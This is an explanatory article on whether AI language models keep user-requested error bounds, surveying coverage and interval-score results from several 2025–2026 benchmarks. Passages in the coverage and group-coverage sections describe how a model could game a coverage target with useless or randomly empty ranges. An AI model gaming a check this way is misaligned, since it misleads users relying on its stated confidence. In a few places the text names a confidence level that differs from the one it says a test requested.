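# Can an AI reliably meet an error bound its user asks for?

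## What does it mean to keep an error bound?

A language model is an AI system that produces text, and the best-known are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask these models for facts and also for estimates, such as what a building job will cost or how long a patient will take to recover. An estimate is hard to act on without some sign of how far off it may be, so a user may add an error bound to the question. An error bound is a limit on how wrong an answer may be, on how often answers may be wrong, or on both. Pollsters and cost engineers attached such limits to their figures long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from statistics.

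### One renovation, three requests

Suppose a homeowner planning to renovate an old house describes the job to a model and gets a cost estimate. She has to decide now how far to trust it, but she won't know how accurate it was until the final bill arrives months later.

A user might ask a model for a range that she can be 90 percent sure contains the final bill for her house. The 90 percent is the requested level, which many papers call the nominal level, and the remaining 10 percent is the allowed miss rate, or alpha. Suppose the model answers 80,000 to 120,000 dollars. That range is right if the bill falls within it, but the model keeps to the 90 percent level only if at least nine in ten of the ranges it gives at that level contain the true value. If fewer do, the model is overconfident. It still keeps to the level if more do, but its ranges are then usually wider than they had to be.

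She might instead ask for one figure within 5 percent of the final bill. The 5 percent is her tolerance, or epsilon, the largest error she will accept. If the model estimates 100,000 dollars and the bill comes to 104,000, the error is just under 4 percent of the bill, which is within her tolerance.

Or she might ask whether the bill will exceed 100,000 dollars, and tell the model to answer only if it is at least 90 percent likely to be right. The model may now decline. Her 90 percent is an accuracy target, p. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) defines keeping such a target as answering correctly on at least a share p of the questions the model chooses to answer. Questions it declines do not count against it.

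Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose putting this request to a model as an exam rule. The prompt includes an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold p, and it lists the marks: one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know", and a loss of p/(1 − p) points for a mistake. If p is 90 percent, a mistake loses 9 points. A model with a 95 percent chance of being right expects 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points from answering, so it should answer. With an 80 percent chance it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should decline. In general, answering with a chance q of being right earns (q − p)/(1 − p) points on average, which is positive exactly when q exceeds p. If the model follows this rule, every answer it gives has a better than 90 percent chance of being correct, so its answers as a whole meet the 90 percent target. This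 holds only in the ideal case, as He and colleagues point out, because a real model may misjudge its own chances.

A model that declines every question never gives a wrong answer, but it is useless. Reports of accuracy should therefore include the answer rate, which is the share of questions the model answers. Many papers call this rate "coverage", which can be confusing because the word has an older, different meaning for ranges.

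### A promise about a series

Say the bill comes to 130,000 dollars, well above the model's range. Was the claim of 90 percent false? From this one house nobody can tell. A forecaster whose 90 percent ranges are exactly right still misses one time in ten, and this may have been that time. A single answer refutes the claim only in odd cases, for instance if the top of the range lies below what the homeowner has already paid her builder. (A claim of 100 percent is different, because one miss is enough to sink it.)

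With more houses, misses become evidence of whether the bound is being kept. If ranges contain the truth 90 percent of the time and one miss does not make another more likely, ten ranges will produce two or more misses about 26 percent of the time, so two misses are no cause for alarm. Four or more will occur only about 1.3 percent of the time. The 90 percent therefore describes a series of answers. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) likewise expect a 95 percent range to contain the truth close to 95 percent of the time under repeated evaluation.

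A tolerance also has to be judged over a series of estimates, but people often give only the size of the acceptable error, as in "within 5 percent", and leave out how often the estimate must stay inside it. If the homeowner means always, no careful estimator could agree to it for an old house whose walls are still closed. If she means more often than not, the promise is of little use to her. Pollsters have long given both numbers. *Margins of Error in Opinion Polls* quotes the Canadian firm Environics, which described a survey of a thousand adults as "accurate within 3.1 percentage points, 19 times out of 20". Pew Research Center similarly explains a margin of 3 points at the 95 percent level by describing what would happen if the pollster ran the same survey 100 times.

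Cost engineers do this too. Western Power, an Australian electricity network company, uses a table of estimate classes whose accuracy ranges apply at an 80 percent level. The widest range, for a first concept, runs from 50 percent below the estimate to 100 percent above it. The tightest, for the last check before tender, is plus or minus 3 percent. The Government of Alberta has a similar table for general construction. In that table, a first rough figure is typically accurate to 20 to 30 percent on the low side and 30 to 50 percent on the high side, and the accuracy gets near 5 percent only when the design is at least 70 percent complete. A homeowner who has described her plans in a paragraph and wants a figure within 5 percent is asking for something professionals do not normally offer at that stage.

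Once the user says how often an estimate must fall within a tolerance, the tolerance becomes a range. An estimate of 100,000 dollars is within 5 percent of the true bill exactly when the bill lies between about 95,240 and 105,260 dollars, so "within 5 percent, nine times out of ten" is a 90 percent range whose width the user has fixed in advance. This is harder to provide than a 90 percent range of any width, which the model can widen until it contains the true bill nine times out of ten. With the width fixed, the model may not have enough information to reach 90 percent, and then the honest reply is that it cannot meet the bound.

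### Coverage, width and the interval score

Observed coverage is the share of a model's ranges that contain the true value. Comparing it with the requested level is the most direct test of a 90 percent claim, and models have often failed this test. In *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), the best of the eleven models reached 79.1 percent.

A model can easily meet a coverage target without giving useful answers. For example, a model asked for 90 percent coverage could answer nine questions about renovation costs with "between 0 and 10 million dollars" and a tenth with "exactly 100,000 dollars". The nine ranges would contain the true costs and the tenth answer almost certainly wouldn't, so observed coverage would be 90 percent, but the user would learn nothing useful. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses an extreme version of this, called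 the Trivial Predictor, as a baseline. For a 90 percent target, it gives nine infinite ranges for every empty one, in a fixed cycle, so its coverage is exactly 90 percent at the end of every cycle, whatever the data are.

Reporting width, the distance between the two ends of a range, as well as coverage helps, because we can then prefer the model with narrower ranges when two models have the same coverage. But average width can mislead too. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two doctors who predict recovery times. Past records show that 60 percent of patients recover within 4 years and 80 percent within 5. Alice tells every patient "0 to 4 years" and is right for 60 percent of them. Bob tells a random three quarters of his patients "0 to 5 years" and tells the rest that they will recover at once. He is right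 for 80 percent of three quarters, which is also 60 percent, and his average width is 3.75 years, compared with Alice's 4. Bob therefore scores better on these two measures, even though he tells a quarter of his patients something absurd and might give a patient who came back a different answer.

What both measures miss is how far off the misses are. The interval score, which Robert Winkler introduced in 1972, takes this into account. For each range it adds a penalty to the width:

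score = width + (2/alpha) × (distance by which the truth falls outside the range)

The score is the width of the range plus a penalty if the truth falls outside it, and lower scores are better. The penalty is the distance from the truth to the nearer end of the range, multiplied by 2/alpha. For a 90 percent range alpha is 0.10, so the multiplier is 20. In thousands of dollars, the homeowner's range of 80 to 120 has a width of 40, and a bill of 130 lies 10 above it, so the score is 40 + 20 × 10 = 240. A more cautious range of 60 to 140 contains the bill, so its score is just its width, 80. If the bill had been 110, the narrow range would have scored better, with 40 against 80. The cautious range's extra width adds 40 to its score every time, while the narrow range risks a much larger penalty when the bill falls outside it.

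The multiplier is set so that forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting their beliefs honestly. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Suppose a forecaster is choosing the top end of a 90 percent range. Raising it by one unit always adds one point to the score, but also removes 20 points if the truth lies above. Raising it therefore lowers the expected score as long as the chance that the truth lies above is greater than 5 percent, and the forecaster should stop where that chance is exactly 5 percent. By the same reasoning, the bottom end belongs where there is a 5 percent chance that the truth lies below. These two ends are the 5th and 95th percentiles of what the forecaster believes.

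Both tricks fail under this scoring rule. Each range from 0 to 10 million dollars scores 10,000 (in thousands), so nine of them make the average bad whatever the tenth scores. At the 60 percent level, the multiplier is 5, so Bob's penalty for each patient he sent home as cured is five times that patient's full recovery time. His expected score is worse than Alice's by at least a quarter of a year, however the recovery times are spread within the figures given.

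The score is in the units of the question, so when scores are combined, an estimate of a national budget would outweigh any number of kitchen estimates. Qin and Andriushchenko deal with this by first taking logarithms of the ends of the range and of the true value, which makes 80 to 120 dollars and 80 to 120 million dollars equally wide. The score shows which forecaster is more useful, but coverage is still needed to check whether a forecaster kept the requested level. For example, someone who knows the building trade well might give ranges only 10 wide and miss a fifth of the bills by 1, for an average score of 14. Their coverage is 80 percent instead of the requested 90, yet their score easily beats that of a forecaster who knows little about the trade but keeps the requested level with ranges 80 wide.

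### The average and the single case

We also need to specify which series of questions the 90 percent refers to. Suppose half of a model's questions are about new kitchens and half are about old houses, and its ranges contain the truth for 100 percent of the kitchens and 80 percent of the old houses. Its average coverage is 90 percent, so the claim is true. But the claim is misleading for the owner of an old house, because the ranges for cases like hers miss 20 percent of the time, twice the rate she agreed to.

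An error bound can hold on average over all questions, which statisticians call marginal coverage, or for each kind of case, which they call conditional coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues explain the difference in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) with the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Her ranges could be right for 95 percent of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. The distinction matters in practice because standard conformal prediction, a method that adjusts ranges using past errors, guarantees marginal coverage, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024).

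*SAGE-CP* (Akhtar and Tanveer, 2026) gives the exact limit on how low coverage can fall for one group. At a requested level of 90 percent, a tenth of all ranges may miss, and in the worst case all of those misses fall in the same group. If alpha is the allowed miss rate and the group makes up a share s of the questions, its coverage can drop to 1 − alpha/s, or to zero if s is no larger than alpha. At the 90 percent level, coverage can drop to 80 percent for a group that makes up half of the questions, as with the old houses, and to 60 percent for one that makes up a quarter. A group that makes up a tenth of the questions can have no coverage at all while the average stays at 90 percent.

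Something close to this happens in real systems. Akhtar and Tanveer tested an image classifier that returns a set of possible labels instead of a numerical range. It handles easy images with one model and passes harder ones on to others. Across ten collections of images, the sets contained the right label 90.0 percent of the time, which was the target. But when each collection was split into the images handled by the first model and those passed on, the rate in the lower-scoring group averaged 62.3 percent, and in three collections it was between about 30 and 37 percent.

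An accuracy target has the same weakness. A model that is right on 99 percent of the easy questions it answers and 81 percent of the hard ones meets a 90 percent target if it answers equal numbers of each. The exam rule from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is stricter here, because a model following it would decline any question it had only an 81 percent chance of getting right.

A model can still game coverage that is checked group by group. If it picks at random which tenth of its questions get the zero-width range, coverage is 90 percent for kitchens, for old houses, and for any other group. Barber and colleagues describe a general version of this, in which a method returns an empty range with a fixed probability regardless of the case. The owner of the old house needs to know both the coverage for houses like hers and how wide those ranges were.

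## How often does the truth fall inside a model's 90 percent range?

It would take years to collect such a record for renovation costs. Researchers have instead tested models on quantities whose true values they already know or will soon learn, such as figures in the news, population statistics and the effects of changes to a call centre. In most of these tests, the models' ranges contained the true value far less often than requested. But in the newest test, from November 2026, the leading models' ranges contained it at least as often as requested. Better models may not be the only reason, because the tests also asked for different confidence levels, supplied different information and used different kinds of true value.

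### Figures in the news

QuantSightBench consists of 1,000 forecasting questions that Qin and Andriushchenko generated from news articles. Each asks for a number that became known between September 2025 and January 2026. One asks by how many million ounces the silver supply will fall short of demand in 2025 (the answer was 117.6), and another asks how many deaths officials will have confirmed in an Air India crash by October 2025 (260). The test included only models whose documented training data ended before September 2025, so that they could not have memorised the answers. In the main version of the test, each model could search a fixed store of about 320,000 news articles before giving its range.

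Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage, 79.1 percent, followed by Grok 4 (76.4) and GPT-5.4 (75.3). GLM-4.7 (62.7) and DeepSeek v3.2 (61.5) had the lowest. About 209 outcomes fell outside Gemini's ranges and about 385 outside DeepSeek's, compared with about 100 expected at 90 percent coverage. If the questions are independent, chance would rarely add more than about 20 misses to that 100. All of these models date from 2025 or early 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Within the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google families, newer models generally had higher coverage than older ones.

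The models rank somewhat differently on interval score than on coverage. GPT-5.1 covered slightly fewer outcomes than GPT-5.4 (74.6 percent) but had a clearly better interval score, because its ranges lay closer to the outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fairly wide ranges and still missed 32 percent of the time. Every model gave wider ranges on questions where its estimates were further off, so width is some guide to a question's difficulty. The extra width wasn't enough to make up for the larger errors.

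Coverage also depended on the size of the answer. Most models' ranges contained more than 80 percent of outcomes between 1 and 10 but less than 65 percent of outcomes above 100,000, and several contained less than half of those larger outcomes. Part of this drop could appear even with a perfectly calibrated forecaster, because sorting questions by outcome puts surprisingly high results in the top group, and those are the results that land above a range. But few surprises are big enough to move a number from the thousands into the hundreds of thousands, so sorting is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

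More information helped some models more than others. Qin and Andriushchenko also ran two simpler versions of the test, one with the question alone and one with a short background text. The background text generally raised coverage. The search tool raised it further for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but did little for the strongest models. GPT-5.1's coverage was lower with the search tool (74.6 percent) than with the background text alone (76.0 to 78.4 percent, depending on how much it reasoned).

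Users can often choose how much a model reasons before it answers, a setting called reasoning effort. Going from low to high effort raised coverage from 65.4 to 72.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, from 69.9 to 72.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 63.1 to 65.0 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1 had its highest coverage at medium effort, and its coverage was slightly lower at high effort than at low. The largest of these gains, about seven points, still left Opus more than 17 points short of the requested 90 percent.

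Coverage was about 86 percent on questions where a model did one round of searching and 65 percent where it did five. The drop probably reflects harder questions rather than the extra searching itself, since a model tends to search again when it has not yet found a clear answer. If the homeowner can see that the model searched five times, she has reason to trust its range less than the average coverage suggests.

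Qin and Andriushchenko also varied the requested confidence level. At 80, 90 and 95 percent, the ranges from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro contained the truth less often than requested, and the shortfall was largest at 95 percent. The ranges widened as the level rose, but not enough.

Many users don't specify a confidence level. When Qin and Andriushchenko removed the 90 percent from the prompt, the share of ranges that contained the truth fell from 75.3 to 68.2 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6 to 67.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Interval scores got more than 50 percent worse. Models sometimes give ranges without a stated level even when the user hasn't asked for a range. For example, when a user asked for the population of Montreal in 2027, GPT-5.1 forecast 4.76 million with a "plausible range" of about 4.52 to 4.96 million. If GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 are typical, ranges without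 a stated level contain the truth about two times in three.

### Statistics about populations

Models have done much worse on questions about existing statistics than on forecasts, even though a forecast can miss because something unexpected happens later. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for 95 percent ranges on 400 such questions, 100 from each of four datasets: personality tests, the American health survey NHANES, health statistics by country, and job advertisements on Glassdoor. One question was what percentage of Americans in 2017 and 2018 had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. The researchers calculated the answers from raw data and chose statistics that published sources do not state word for word, so models had to work them out from related knowledge.

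The truth fell inside the models' 90 percent ranges only 9 to 44 percent of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. The models included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest at the start of 2026.

Model size made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.5 covered 42.6 percent of the true values, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, covered 9.5 percent. Across all the reasoning models, higher reasoning effort produced wider ranges relative to the estimates but had no consistent or significant effect on coverage. This comparison is a little uncertain because some models left many questions unanswered at low effort. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, gave no usable answer to 21.5 percent of the questions at low effort but answered all of them at high effort, and the ones it skipped seem to have been harder.

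In a smaller trial with 25 questions from each collection, Hobor and colleagues let four models search the web and measured accuracy instead of coverage. Overall, searching made the estimates worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5's typical error more than doubled, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose by 77 percent. GPT-5.2, the least accurate of the four, seemed to improve, but the comparison covered only 32 matched questions and the change was not statistically significant.

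Some of the misses came from estimates that were far off. On the NHANES questions, the models' median answer was 18.0 percent, while the true median was 40.3 percent, so a range around the lower number would have to be very wide to reach the higher one. Hobor and colleagues found that conformal prediction could repair the coverage with a multiplier of 2 to 5, which they describe as widening the ranges two to five times. But their formula adds the multiplied width on both sides of the estimate, which makes the new ranges four to ten times as wide.

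The wording of the request may also have lowered coverage. The prompt asked for a "95% confidence interval", which in survey statistics normally describes the error from questioning a sample instead of everyone. With 500 respondents and a true rate of 40 percent, that error is about 4 points either way. A model that reports this kind of interval leaves out its own uncertainty about what the survey found, which may be several times larger. Hobor and colleagues did not test other wordings, so it isn't clear how much the wording matters.

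An older test used two of the same sources and had more mixed results. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, about 178 statistics from NHANES, Glassdoor and PitchBook, a database of company finance. A typical statistic is the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and meet one or two other criteria. The models had to answer with a probability curve, giving its centre and spread. Their instructions were to make the spread reflect uncertainty about the group's average, not differences between individuals.

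Renda and colleagues compared each model's estimates with estimates made using only five people, companies or job advertisements drawn at random from the group in question. Most models had average errors no smaller than those of the five-case estimates, so Renda and colleagues put the value of a model's estimate at about five data samples. The estimates of o4-mini were closer to the truth than the five-case estimates for 74 percent of the health statistics, 51 percent of the finance ones and 37 percent of the job ones. When the comparison used 30 cases instead of five, o4-mini was closer for only 38 percent of the health statistics and 9 percent of the job ones, but still for 51 percent of the finance ones. Company funding is very uneven, which may be why 30 companies were no better a guide than five.

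The spreads also varied by subject. If a forecaster's belief follows a normal curve and its spread is right, about 80 percent of true values lie within 1.3 standard deviations of the centre. On company finance, even the best models needed around three standard deviations to reach 80 percent. A 90 percent range extends only about 1.6 standard deviations each way, so it would have contained well under 80 percent of the true values on these questions. The models were overconfident on health as well, but on jobs their spreads were, if anything, too wide. Their estimates on jobs were also less accurate than the five-case estimate, so a model can be inaccurate on a subject without being overconfident. Renda and colleagues tried other instructions, reasoning settings and ways of asking for the curve, and none made much difference. All six models are now old, and the result is mainly useful as evidence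 that overconfidence can depend on the subject.

### Effects estimated from data

A model can also work as a data analyst, writing and running its own code. It can then calculate a range with standard statistical methods, which are a better basis than memory. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models on this kind of work, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which are much newer than the models in the tests above. Each task includes a short story and a question, such as how much a treatment changes an outcome on average, and most also include a table of data. The researchers generated the data from hidden equations, so they know the true effect. For some tasks, the model had to give its estimate with a 95 percent range.

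Coverage of average effects was below 95 percent for every model, both on an exam that resembles real data sets and on a harder one. The evidence about any single model is thin, because each model took each exam three times and each run had only seven tasks of this type on the first exam and 34 on the second. A single miss in a run of seven tasks lowers coverage for that run to 86 percent.

Leban and colleagues also pooled all 2,231 ranges across effect types, models and runs, and found that 39 percent contained the truth. Coverage was 56 percent on the first exam and 37 percent on the harder one. They point out that the results of Hobor and colleagues, Renda and colleagues, and Epstein and colleagues follow the same pattern.

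Coverage was 79 percent with clean data and 29 percent with the noisiest, though the first figure comes from only about 70 ranges, 15 of which missed. In the noisy tasks, the researchers replaced important columns of the table with noisy measurements and left the true values in only a small part of the rows. On the noisiest data, the ranges that contained the truth had a median width about 1.7 times that of the ranges that missed. So some models did widen their ranges to allow for bad measurements, but not often enough.

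Leban and colleagues classify 72 percent of the misses as acceptably centred but too narrow. Making these ranges 2.7 times as wide would have captured the truth in half of them. In most of the other misses, the estimate itself was too far off.

The 72 percent figure probably overstates how good the estimates are, though. In one task the true effect was −0.121. Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with a range from −0.048 to 0.013, and all eight leading models' ranges missed the true effect in all three runs. Claude's estimate is a seventh of the true effect, but it counts as acceptable because the scoring divides the error by one plus the size of the true effect. The result is 0.104 / 1.121, or about 0.09, well inside the limit of 0.25. For small effects, "centred but too narrow" can therefore include estimates that a user would consider plainly wrong.

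GLM 5.3 had the highest coverage in the pooled results. When its ranges missed the truth but were acceptably centred, they typically needed to be 1.8 times as wide to include it. GPT-5.5 and the small model Gemma 4 26B had the lowest coverage, and their acceptably centred misses typically needed to be six to eight times as wide. GPT-6 Astra's coverage was 46 percent, clearly better than GPT-5.5's but well below the 90 percent the prompt requested.

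### Changes to a call centre

*RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026), a test about business decisions, had the opposite result. It used 14 fictional banks, each with a simulated call centre based on real call records from 1999. Ten models had to predict how changes such as cutting about two staff members, offering callbacks or introducing an AI voice agent would each affect five outcomes, including the average wait and the share of callers who hang up. They gave an 80 percent range for each effect. Every model made two attempts at each bank, all at the end of October 2026 and at its highest reasoning setting.

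The leading forecasters' 90 percent ranges contained the true effect 80 to 100 percent of the time. Siddiqui and Perera conclude that these ranges were, if anything, wider than necessary. GPT-6 Astra had the best forecasts by interval score, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Two cheaper models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did much worse, with ranges that often covered only 11 to 50 percent of the effects. The results are spans rather than one percentage per model, so they don't show exactly how far above 80 percent Astra was.

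Astra's ranges were far from precise, but they weren't so wide that they were useless. Siddiqui and Perera measure each outcome in units of its ordinary variation when nothing changes. Their baseline always predicts no effect, with a range of zero width, and scores 10.19. At the 80 percent level, each unit of distance outside the range adds 10 points, so the average effect must have been about 1.02 units in size. Astra's score was 77 percent lower than the baseline's, or about 2.3. The score includes the width of the range, so Astra's ranges were at most about 2.3 units wide on average, a little over twice the size of the average effect.

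For example, in one of its own plans, Astra proposed that a bank move staff hours to the evenings and the busiest part of the morning. It forecast an average wait of 40 seconds, with an 80 percent range of 33 to 48, and the wait in the simulation was 38 seconds. It also forecast that 11.0 percent of callers would hang up, with a range of 9.8 to 12.4, and the simulated figure was 10.6 percent.

Models from every developer exaggerated some effects, including models with high coverage. They predicted that a voice agent would raise the share of customers who call again by about half a percentage point, when the simulated rise was 0.10 points. They also expected callbacks to shorten the wait by 1.1 to 5.4 seconds, when the true reduction was 0.2 seconds. The leading models' ranges were wide enough to include the true value despite most errors of this kind, but a manager who looked only at the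 central estimates would have overestimated how much these changes matter.

A second part of the study used 33 changes that real organisations had made. In sixteen, software teams adopted AI coding tools. Nine were at government contact centres, six came from randomised workplace trials and two from an American bank. Siddiqui and Perera disguised the cases and left out those whose outcomes a model already seemed to know. Twelve models then forecast the effects, again with 80 percent ranges.

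The models ranked almost the same on the real changes as in the simulation, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order). Models that covered more of the simulated effects also tended to cover more of the real ones, with a correlation of 0.78. But a correlation only compares the order of the models, so it could be just as high if every model's coverage had been 40 points lower on the real changes. Siddiqui and Perera don't report coverage percentages for the real changes, and other researchers can't calculate them because the simulator and the real cases are private.

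On the real changes, Siddiqui and Perera compared each model with a cautious forecast that predicts no effect and takes its range from the ups and downs before the change. At least eight of the twelve models had better interval scores than this forecast, which would have been difficult if they had frequently missed by a lot. That is somewhat reassuring, but a good score does not guarantee 80 percent coverage.

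### Why the results differ

| Test | Subject of the ranges | Requested level | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Future figures in the news | 90% | 61.5–79.1% |
| Hobor and colleagues | Existing population statistics | 95% | 9–44% |
| Leban and colleagues | Effects estimated from data | 95% | 39% for all models together |
| Siddiqui and Perera | Effects of changes in a simulated call centre | 80% | 80–100% for the leading forecasters, often 11–50% for two weaker models |

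Stronger models tend to have better coverage when they answer the same questions. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better than Claude Haiku 4.5 on population statistics, and in the call centre the gap between the leading models and the two weakest was even larger. But in the autumn of 2026, a strong model could still have poor coverage on some tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which took part in both of the newest tests, had the best forecasts in the call centre, yet its 95 percent ranges in *CausalDS* contained the truth only 46 percent of the time.

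The high coverage in the call centre must have come mostly from something about the task other than the lower requested level. An 80 percent range should be narrower than a 95 percent range for the same quantity. Astra's 95 percent ranges in *CausalDS* contained only 46 percent of the effects, so 80 percent ranges inside them would have contained at most 46 percent.

One likely reason is that the models had different information. Leban and colleagues deliberately damaged much of their data, and nearly all the data tasks in the harder exam used the two noisiest versions. With clean data, coverage across all twelve models was 79 percent, much closer to the requested level. In the call centre, the models received 26 weeks of management reports, the staff roster and a cost sheet, which described a system with fairly simple rules in which calls arrive, people wait, and some hang up.

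How a model produces its range may also matter. In *CausalDS*, nearly all the leading models' failed estimates came with a range from a standard statistical formula or from repeated resampling of the data. Such a range normally shows how much an estimate would vary from one sample to the next if the method were right. When noisy measurements pull the estimate away from the truth, the range can stay narrow and miss it. There is no ready-made formula for the effect of a voice agent at a fictional bank, so a model has to estimate its uncertainty without one.

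The call centre test was probably also easier because of the kind of true values it used. Siddiqui and Perera drew many of the hidden values from published findings. For example, the share of calls that a voice agent resolves without staff lay between 14 and 36 percent, based on a customer survey by the research firm Gartner. The time that AI assistance saves staff lay between 0 and 13 percent, based on a well-known study of AI at work. A model that can recall these findings can narrow down where the hidden values lie. Some of the effects were also easy to work out exactly. Offering callbacks does not change how many people are on duty, so its effect on staff costs is zero under the simulator's formula.

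Real outcomes can fall outside the range of earlier studies. A voice agent at an actual bank might resolve 5 percent of calls, and an old house might need new foundations. Of the tests with published coverage, the news forecasts are the closest to the homeowner's question, because they also concern a single future number in the real world. The best coverage on those forecasts was 79.1 percent for a requested 90 percent, from models now at least two generations behind the strongest. Coverage for the 33 real changes would show whether newer models do better on such outcomes, but Siddiqui and Perera have not published it.

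## Why are the ranges too narrow, and does asking for more certainty widen them?

A user who finds that a model's 90 percent ranges miss too often might ask for 99 percent instead. This should help, because if a forecaster's belief follows a normal curve, her 99 percent range is about 1.6 times as wide as her 90 percent one. But when Epstein and colleagues tried this on several small models in October 2025, the ranges contained the truth about equally often at every level they requested. What a user can do depends on the cause. A model may be wrong about which values are likely, or it may estimate them reasonably well but convert those estimates into a range badly.

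### Pennies over Pennsylvania

Their test, FermiEval, uses questions from Science Olympiad, an American school competition, that call for a rough estimate. One is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10^13), and another is how many pounds of ants there are on Earth if all the humans weigh a trillion pounds (about 10^11). The answer is always a power of ten, and the models had to give a range from one whole power of ten to another. Epstein and colleagues used 500 questions to adjust their methods and another 500 to test them. The main models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, all cheap even then and now long out of date.

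The requested levels were 90, 95, 99 and 99.8 percent. At 99 percent, the ranges contained the true power of ten only 65 percent of the time on average, and coverage was similar at the other levels. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63 percent at the 90 percent level, 59 percent at 95 and 64 percent at 99. With 500 questions, each of these figures could be off by about four points by chance, so the dip at 95 means little. The format may also hide small changes, because a range can only grow by a factor of ten at a time. A model that needed slightly more room at 95 percent than at 90 might have kept the same ends. This explanation is less convincing for the step from 90 to 99 percent, where the range should grow considerably.

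Epstein and colleagues also got ranges from GPT-4o-mini without asking for them. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The researchers told the model to answer with only a whole number, the power of ten, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They then added numbers to a set, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passed the requested level. The range ran from the smallest number in the set to the largest. For example, suppose the model gives 13 a probability of 50 percent, 14 25 percent, 12 20 percent and 15 5 percent. The first three total 95 percent, so the 90 percent range runs from 10^12 to 10^14.

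Ranges made this way contained the truth 85, 89 and 90 percent of the time when the requested levels were 90, 95 and 99 percent. The interval score improved at the two higher levels but worsened at 90 percent, rising from 27.9 to 33.3. At that level, either the ranges widened too much for the coverage they gained, or the remaining misses were very large.

The paper's other repair is conformal prediction. On questions with known answers, the method measures how far each true answer lies outside the model's range, counting the distance as negative if the answer lies inside. With 500 such questions and a 90 percent target, it takes the 451st smallest distance and moves both ends of every new range outwards by that much. For 99 percent it takes the 496th, and for 99.8 percent the 500th, which is the largest. Coverage was then close to the requested level for every model, and the interval score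 fell by about 25 percent on average at the 90 percent level and 59 percent at the 99 percent level. But every range grows by the same number of powers of ten, whether the question is easy or hard, and the repair doesn't explain why the original ranges were too narrow.

### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues call their explanation the perception tunnel. They assume that everything a model has learned, together with the question, determines a full belief, meaning a probability for each possible answer. In their account, a single query uses only a random slice of this belief, which holds a fixed share b of the probability, and the model treats that slice as the whole.

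Suppose a model's full belief is that the renovation will cost between 50,000 and 150,000 dollars, with every value equally likely. Its correct 90 percent range leaves out 5 percent at each end and runs from 55,000 to 145,000. If b is 0.65, one query might use the slice from 60,000 to 125,000, and leaving out 5 percent of that slice at each end gives a range of about 63,000 to 122,000. Another query might use the slice from 80,000 to 145,000 and give a range of about 83,000 to 142,000. Both ranges are 58,500 dollars wide, so each contains 58.5 percent of the full belief instead of 90 percent.

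The arithmetic is the same for a belief of any shape. The slice contains a share b of the probability, and the range keeps a share 1 − alpha of the slice, so the range contains b × (1 − alpha) of the whole. If the full belief is well calibrated, this is also how often the range will contain the truth:

observed coverage = b × requested level

However much certainty the user asks for, coverage can't rise above b. With b at 0.65, the formula gives these figures for GPT-4o-mini:

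| Requested level | Predicted coverage (b = 0.65) | Written ranges | Ranges from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 62% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% | 90% |

The predictions are close to the coverage of the written ranges, but this is weak support because the value 0.65 comes from the same data. Assuming that the range stays the same at every requested level would fit at least as well, since a constant coverage of 62 percent is within three points of all three results.

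Testing lower confidence levels would separate these two possibilities. At 50 percent, a model with a tunnel of 0.65 should cover the truth about 33 percent of the time, while a model that ignores the level should still cover it about 62 percent of the time. FermiEval doesn't test levels below 90 percent. The newer models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested at 80, 90 and 95 percent widened their ranges as the level rose, so they at least weren't ignoring it.

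If the hypothesis is right, a model's ranges should also vary when someone repeats the question. In the renovation example, the low end should fall anywhere between about $53,000 and $88,000. If repeated ranges hardly vary and still miss too often, the hypothesis does not explain the misses.

Because b can't exceed 1, a tunnel can never make ranges too wide. But the leading models' ranges in the simulated call centre were, if anything, too wide, as were the spreads that older models gave for job statistics. Epstein and colleagues let b differ from model to model and from question to question, so they could reply that those models had no tunnel on those tasks. That would reconcile the hypothesis with the results, but the hypothesis would then predict very little, at least until someone can say in advance when b will be small.

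If the hypothesis is right, the user can correct the narrow ranges by asking the same question many times. For a 90 percent range, the user takes the 5th percentile of all the low ends and the 95th percentile of all the high ends. In the renovation example, the low ends are spread evenly from 53,250 to 88,250 dollars, so their 5th percentile is 55,000. The high ends are spread evenly from 111,750 to 146,750, so their 95th percentile is 145,000. These are exactly the ends of the correct range. Epstein and colleagues prove that with enough queries this works for any b, so the user doesn't need to know how narrow the tunnel is. With 100 queries, the homeowner would use roughly the fifth-lowest low end and the fifth-highest high end. A 99 percent range depends on the most extreme half percent on each side, so it would take several hundred queries.

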